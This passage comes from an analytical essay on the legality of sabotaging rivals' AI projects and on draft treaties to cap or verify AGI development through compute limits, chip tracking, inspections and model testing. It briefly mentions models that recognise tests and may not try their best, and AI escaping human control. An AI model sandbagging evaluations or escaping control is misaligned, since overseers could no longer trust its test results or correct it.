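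A state carrying out the threat would begin by spying on its rival's project and could then covertly corrupt the project's training runs. If that failed, it could attack the power supply or cooling of the data centres, and finally bomb them. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the threat is credible because large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. They recommend that states make the steps of escalation clear to one another and build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

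The legal difficulties grow with each step:

| Action | Rule it might break | Obstacle to justifying it |
|---|---|---|
| Spying on a developer | No general ban on espionage, though the methods may violate sovereignty | Often none needed |
| Secretly corrupting a training run | Respect for sovereignty, and the ban on coercive interference | The rival must usually have broken the law first |
| Destroying power or cooling equipment by a cyberattack | Probably the ban on force | Only self-defence or the Security Council could justify it |
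| Bombing a data centre | The ban on force | Same as for a destructive cyberattack |

The United Nations Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against one another. In 1996, the International Court of Justice explained that a threat is illegal if carrying it out would be illegal. Threatening sabotage to deter a rival therefore has a legal problem even if no attack ever takes place, at least when the threat includes bombing.

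The UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments also accept a right to act against an attack that is about to happen, but training a model is not an attack. The danger from a rival's superintelligence would lie months or years ahead and would depend on what the rival did with it. If the main fear was that the rival would lose control, there might be no attack by a state. In 1981, Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor and claimed self-defence because it believed Iraq would use the reactor to make nuclear weapons. The Security Council unanimously condemned the raid.

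In 1996 the ICJ could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's very survival was at stake. Supporters of sabotage might say that superintelligence creates such a case, but the court was discussing which weapons a state could use in self-defence, so the state would first have to be entitled to defend itself.

Corrupting a training run without damaging equipment is easier to defend, because it probably isn't a use of force. International law permits countermeasures, which are otherwise illegal acts that a victim uses to make a state that has broken a legal duty comply again. They must be proportionate, and the victim must normally demand compliance first, though it can act sooner in an emergency. No rule forbids a country to train a powerful AI, so the saboteur would have to prove that the rival had been negligent, and would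 face the same difficulties as B did against A. A clearer legal duty to control AI would therefore also make some sabotage easier to justify.

The remaining excuse is necessity, which can apply even if the rival has done nothing wrong. It requires a grave and imminent danger that the state cannot avoid in any other way, and it never justifies the use of force. In 1997, the ICJ rejected Hungary's claim that environmental dangers had made it necessary to abandon work on a dam project with Slovakia, because the dangers were too uncertain. The court said that a distant danger can count as imminent only if it is certain to come. Under the precautionary principle, by contrast, states should act before they are certain. A government might therefore have a duty to regulate its own developers on evidence far too weak to excuse an attack on another state's developers.

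A state also can't use necessity as an excuse if it helped to create the danger, and a country that had urged its own companies to reach superintelligence first would struggle to show that it hadn't done so.

The UN Security Council can authorise force against a threat to international peace, so a strike on a data centre could in principle be lawful. But the United States and China can each veto such a resolution, and either would almost certainly do so to protect its own data centres.

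## What a new treaty could limit and verify

The general duties in existing law leave each government to decide how much danger to accept. A treaty could set a specific limit and give states a way to check that others respect it. Negotiators could limit the conditions in which developers work, the compute they use for training, what their models can do, or how fast they progress. Their choice would largely determine what inspectors have to look for.

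### The proposals

Martin and Kelly propose a treaty that would require states to control how developers build frontier models and AGI, to report on this work and to accept verification. The treaty would not cover other AI, and they think this narrow scope makes states more likely to agree. States could begin with a framework convention that contains general duties and add specific ones in a later protocol. Alternatively, the few states that lead in AI could start by themselves, as a small group did with the Montreal Protocol and the Partial Test Ban Treaty.

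Martin and Kelly call these preliminary ideas. They don't specify which models the treaty would cover, who would inspect them or how a state could leave. They suggest negotiating the treaty through the G7's Hiroshima process or the Global Partnership on AI, but China belongs to neither.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, have written a complete draft with 15 articles. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. They want to halt progress towards superintelligence until people can build it safely, which they think could take decades. Their main limits apply to the number of operations in a training run:

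- Below 10^22, anyone could train a model freely.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Above 10^24, states would ban training altogether.

Companies could keep using their existing models, but could add no more than 10^23 operations of further training. An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would make decisions by consensus. A technical body would organise inspections and adjust the limits, subject to a veto by either country. A state could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its machines for making advanced chips. If it then tried to build superintelligence, other states could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force.

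Scher and colleagues want to prevent the accidental as well as deliberate development of ASI. Because nobody knows where the point of no return is, states would also promise not to permit activities that "materially advance toward ASI".

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would let development continue as long as models passed tests. National AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold, and public evaluators with deep access to models above it would test them at intervals during development. The treaty would therefore also cover models that a company only uses internally. Accredited auditors would check the company's security and risk management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the company's government would have to make the company pause. The proposal doesn't specify a number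 for the threshold or include terms for leaving the treaty.

In the Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, more than 200 prominent signatories asked governments to agree on prohibitions with robust enforcement by the end of 2026. The prohibitions would restrict both what AI systems may do and what people may do with them, according to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*. The call does not include a draft agreement, so governments would have to work out the institutions and exit rules.

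None of these proposals directly limits the pace of AI development. In Gan's model, a common rule restricts the share of compute that labs devote to capability research. Such a rule would be hard to check, because inspectors would need to know what each calculation was for as well as how large it was. A limit on training compute is a cruder way to slow developers down, but it is easier to measure.

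### Why a fixed compute cap weakens

Scher and colleagues would rather limit models' capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict them before training. Compute is easier to control because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips.

Proposed compute limits vary widely. Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft of a global moratorium, sets a threshold of 10^21 operations, according to Scholefield and colleagues. The campaign group PauseAI proposes 10^25, ten thousand times higher. Scher and colleagues, who describe their numbers as best guesses, would start their ban at about a third of the compute that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model.

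A fixed cap also becomes less strict over time, because developers find ways to get the same results with less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that takes C operations today will take C/rᵗ after t years. The table applies this to a capability that now takes 10^25 operations:

| Yearly improvement | Compute needed after two years | Time until it fits under a cap of 10^24 | Time until it needs no approval (10^22) |
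|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 3.1 × 10^24 | 3.9 years | 11.8 years |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^23 | 1.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 9 times | 1.2 × 10^23 | 1.0 years | 3.1 years |

Scher and colleagues take their rate of three from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Its 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months is equivalent to a yearly improvement of between 1.8 and 5.3 times, so a rate of six is slightly above the range. But the study covered models from 2012 to 2023, before AI did much of the work of improving AI. If AI doubled the pace of this research, each year would bring two years' progress, and a rate of three would become nine. This is worth considering because METR estimates that benchmark scores at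 Anthropic are growing 1.9 times as fast as before, though that estimate doesn't measure how efficiently the company uses compute.

Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues credit the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with a 7.2-fold saving in computing power, which would take nearly two years at the usual rate of progress.

A fixed cap on training compute would slow progress rather than stop it. According to a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier models was growing four to five times a year. Combined with a threefold annual improvement in algorithms, this is equivalent to 12 to 15 times more compute each year. Under a fixed cap, only the threefold improvement would remain. Measured in orders of magnitude, progress would continue at a little over 40% of its earlier speed.

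To offset progress at this rate, a treaty body would have to divide the cap by three every year. To allow the equivalent of a doubling of compute each year, it would still have to lower the cap by a third annually. Miotti and Wasil want member states to review the limit at least once a year, by which time a threefold improvement would have made it three times too loose. Other researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues suggest a review every couple of months, by which time the limit would be about 20% too loose. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

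Lower caps are also harder to enforce. The MIRI draft leaves groups of up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips unmonitored. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. With a threefold improvement each year, this limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and two after two years to give the same protection. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues consider unacceptable and perhaps impossible.

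For this reason, the draft would also ban research on methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, on training methods that avoid monitored sites, and on better AI chips. Researchers could still develop AI for specific purposes such as medical diagnosis. A permanent cap makes little sense without this ban, but the ban is probably the hardest part of the draft to enforce, since a few people with ordinary computers might discover a better method.

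Some supporters of racing argue that a halt would also hold back safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, explain that alignment researchers may need more capable systems to study, and that such systems could do some of the research themselves. Scher and colleagues reply that early AGI might be too weak to solve alignment quickly, while a more capable system would be riskier to rely on. Neither side can show how much alignment research today's models make possible. If researchers could learn little more from them, a long halt would bring less safety than its supporters expect.

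The MIRI draft may also have come too late in one respect. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was not obvious that existing models could do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence. They warned that if a model could substantially automate AI research, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new models. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that such a model may be close. A treaty that left companies free to run their existing models might then fail to stop progress toward superintelligence.

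### What inspectors could find

New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would track every new AI chip from the factory to a registered data centre. Taiwan could take part through a side agreement, as it already does with nuclear inspections.

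Finding chips that people already own would be harder. Governments would have 120 days to register every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, and move it into a monitored site. They could look for these clusters using sales records, customs data and interviews with technicians. Scholefield and colleagues consider customs and financial records the most feasible form of verification, followed by remote sensing, then inspections, then devices built into chips.

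The next table shows what someone could do with a hidden cluster. The costs cover only the chips, at 2025 prices. The times are based on Scher and colleagues' assumption that the chips use fast, low-precision arithmetic and run at half their maximum speed.

| H100s hidden | Cost | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^25 | Could others find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $0.5 million | 2 years | 20 years | Very difficult |
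| 100 | $3 million | 4 months | 3 years | Difficult |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 12 days | 4 months | Unclear |
| 10,000 | $310 million | 28 hours | 12 days | Probably |
| 100,000 | $3.1 billion | 3 hours | 28 hours | Yes |

A cap of 10^24 FLOP is much harder to verify than to write into a treaty. The greatest problem is that a cluster of about 1,000 chips could exceed the cap within two weeks, and Scher and colleagues aren't sure that intelligence agencies could find such a cluster.

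Monitoring electricity use helps mainly to detect the largest sites. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them at full power need 70 megawatts before cooling. A thousand need about one megawatt with cooling, a load that a government could easily hide in a factory or a military base.

Inspectors at a registered data centre would need to know whether its chips were training a new model or running an existing one. They could measure power, heat and network traffic, or repeat a sample of the declared calculations to see whether the results matched. They could also connect the chips with slow cables, because training a model requires much faster connections than running one. This safeguard would fail if researchers learned to train large models over slow connections, so the draft would ban that research too.

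A state that suspected a secret site could request a challenge inspection. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and until then other states could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. However, the executive council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China, which would both sit on the council, could each block inspections of their own territory. Both would keep their own intelligence services and receive everything the technical body learned, but the draft treaty needs a different voting rule for inspections to deter its two most important members.

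Inspections would also expose developers' secrets. A developer seeking approval for a training run would have to show the technical body all of its code and data. Inspectors couldn't take copies away, but they could remember what they saw. These secrets would be less useful while the treaty prevented anyone from using them to build a larger model, but they would become valuable again if the treaty collapsed. Coe and Vaynman identified this problem in earlier arms control. The draft addresses it by allowing less intrusive checks at sensitive military sites, but this is only a partial solution because a state that wanted to cheat would probably choose one of those sites.

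Devices built into chips could reduce the need for on-site inspections. They might securely report a chip's location or the kind of work it had done, or stop it from working without a licence. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that developing a version able to withstand a hostile government would take two to five years, though weaker versions could be ready within months. By late 2025 they had seen no significant progress. Adding the devices to existing chips might take another one or two years, and replacing the chips might take four. On these estimates, developing and installing the secure version would take at least three years, during which a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms would reduce the compute needed for a given capability 27-fold. Until then, inspectors would have to visit in person, or owners would have to switch their chips off.

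Unlike chip records, independent tests could reveal what a model can do. But Scholefield and colleagues report that, according to the UK's AI Security Institute, tests can't yet certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test of a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes may not be dangerous in practice. Treating a failed test as a sign of safety assumes that the model tried its best, which evaluators can no longer take for granted because some models can now recognise tests.

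When tests are inconclusive, whether a project may continue depends on who bears the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues want safety institutes to be "convinced" that a model poses no unacceptable risk. That standard would stop a project with inconclusive tests, but they require a pause only when the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which would let it continue. A treaty would have to choose between these rules. It would also have to deal with conflicts of interest, because a country might let only its own institute examine its models closely and expect other countries to accept the results.

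Whistleblowers could expose projects that satellites and sales records miss. Under the MIRI draft, states would have to protect them from retaliation and offer them asylum, and employers couldn't enforce confidentiality agreements against them. If each member of a secret project had an independent 1% chance per year of reporting it, the chance of at least one report within a year would be 78% for a team of 150, but only 18% for a team of 20. If fear lowered each person's chance to 0.1%, the figure for the larger team would fall to 14%. Whistleblowers are therefore more useful against large projects in fairly open countries than against small teams in police states.

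The cost of all this is uncertain. The MIRI draft leaves the budget to the executive council, whose members would pay. For some idea of the scale, the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, with over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. An AI inspectorate would have fewer large sites to watch at first but would need people there continuously. The halt would probably cost far more than the inspectors, because companies have built data centres expecting to train larger models.

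### How well the designs would work

A treaty is more likely to slow a race if it makes winning less valuable and if those who create a shared risk pay for it. It should also reveal abilities that developers have missed or hidden, and leave a margin of safety, because nobody knows where the dangerous threshold lies. None of the designs does all four:

| What the treaty limits | Makes winning less valuable? | Makes risk-takers pay? | Reveals hidden abilities? | Leaves a margin? |
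|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions of development | No | Only if states add penalties | A little, through reports | Yes, if containment works |
| Training compute and research | Yes, except for a successful cheat | Yes, through sanctions or force | Finds chips better than abilities | Yes, but it shrinks |
| Tested capability | No, unless states share the benefits | Partly, through pauses | Yes, if the tests work | Little |
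| Red lines | No | Depends on enforcement | Only with good tests | Depends on where the lines are |
| Pace | Reduces the reward for speed | Not by itself | No | Gives safety research more time |

An underrated advantage of rules on the conditions of development is that nobody would need to know exactly where the threshold for general capability was. If developers had to build every frontier model in a sealed facility, a model that crossed the threshold unnoticed would do so inside one. But the treaty would still need a trigger, probably a compute threshold, to decide which models the rule covered. The rule would also deprive companies of most of the value of internal deployment, since a sealed model can't work on a company's connected systems. Companies would resist this strongly, and their governments would be tempted to define "sealed" loosely.

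A compute cap creates the widest safety margin, but it also makes cheating more rewarding. If everyone else has stopped, a secret project can gain a lead that it could not have had in an open race. Detection would have to improve as the treaty became more successful.

The cap would at least replace an unknown threshold with a known number. Students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments cooperated much better when they knew the threshold. But they knew that missing it would bring disaster, whereas a company that slightly exceeded a legal cap would probably come to no harm. So the cap would restrain developers only if other states punished violations.

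Testing models during development would interfere least with useful AI, and it is the only measure here that checks directly for hidden abilities. It comes late, though, because the model must exist first. If developers had already connected the model to their systems, a failed test might reveal that they had reached general AI capability unprepared, rather than prevent it. Red lines would also come too late unless governments set them well short of the danger. For example, a ban on AI that escapes human control would be far too late if it applied only after the escape.

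Countries outside the treaty could undermine any of these designs. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together but restrained nobody else, another competitor might catch up in a couple of years. To prevent this, members would refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making machines to outsiders. This would pressure most countries, but China less if it stayed out, because it is developing its own chip industry. Scholefield and colleagues describe a milder proposal by Trager and others, in which an international body certifies countries and members don't trade AI products with uncertified ones. That fits Hoffman and colleagues' finding that treaties work better when they concern trade and include enforcement.

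A treaty could also entrench today's leading companies. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models that had exceeded their proposed cap by mid-2025. The owners could keep selling these models, but no newcomer could train a rival of the same size with today's methods. Audits would also favor large companies, which can afford them more easily, but the effect would be smaller. Governments could reduce the advantage by taxing the protected profits or requiring companies to license their older models, though neither idea is part of the draft.

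The MIRI draft would give even more power to two governments. The United States and China could veto any change and approve or refuse other countries' larger training runs. States would also track AI researchers' jobs and interview them about their work. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that without a treaty, one to ten people might control superintelligence. This argument is persuasive if superintelligence is near and someone could control it. If superintelligence is decades away, people would live under the new surveillance for a long time before it offered any protection.

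Finally, a halt would delay the benefits of better AI. The MIRI draft would let people use existing models and would exempt work such as medical technology and self-driving cars. This would preserve some of the benefits, but not the discoveries that only a more capable general system could make. A conditional treaty would give up much less, which is its main attraction for anyone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely.

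### Negotiations up to December 2026

No government has formally proposed any of these treaties. The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2026 (discussed in EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance*, 2026), and new co-chairs are preparing a second. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) suggests that they base it on the work of the UN's new scientific panel on AI. That might help governments agree on the dangers, which they have not yet done. The Center's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) notes that governments and companies disagree about the risks, the necessary safeguards and who should set them.

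Rich and poor countries also worry about different things. *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Goldberg's interview with Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, discusses why governments in the Global South perceive the risks differently from the few countries that lead AI development. Many governments might therefore see a treaty concerned only with superintelligence as addressing somebody else's problem.

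A binding UN treaty on AGI is unlikely to come soon, because many countries won't support even a UN role in discussing AI. On 25 November, a General Assembly committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over objections from the United States and the European Union. The resolution, which wouldn't limit anyone's AI, would endorse the UN as a forum where governments can discuss how civilian AI might help development, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

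Talks on autonomous weapons show how slow such negotiations can be. The UN began discussing these weapons in 2013, and Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a legally binding agreement by 2026. On 21 November, countries meeting in Geneva agreed only to work on a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that activists blamed Russia and the United States for the weak result. The talks require consensus, so any country can block an agreement. This is a good reason to begin an AGI treaty with a few leading states, as Martin and Kelly suggest, although those states also have the most to give up.

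The call for red lines asked for an agreement by the end of 2026, but governments had not agreed on any by late November. The talks between the United States and China are more promising. Scher and colleagues don't expect states to accept their treaty all at once, so they describe smaller steps towards it. Early steps include secure communication between officials, which the new incident channel could provide if it works. The two governments would also warn each other before very large training runs and, each year, exchange confidential lists of their most dangerous systems and largest data centres. These steps would give both sides practice at checking each other's claims before they had to rely on the results, without limiting either country's AI or requiring foreign inspectors.
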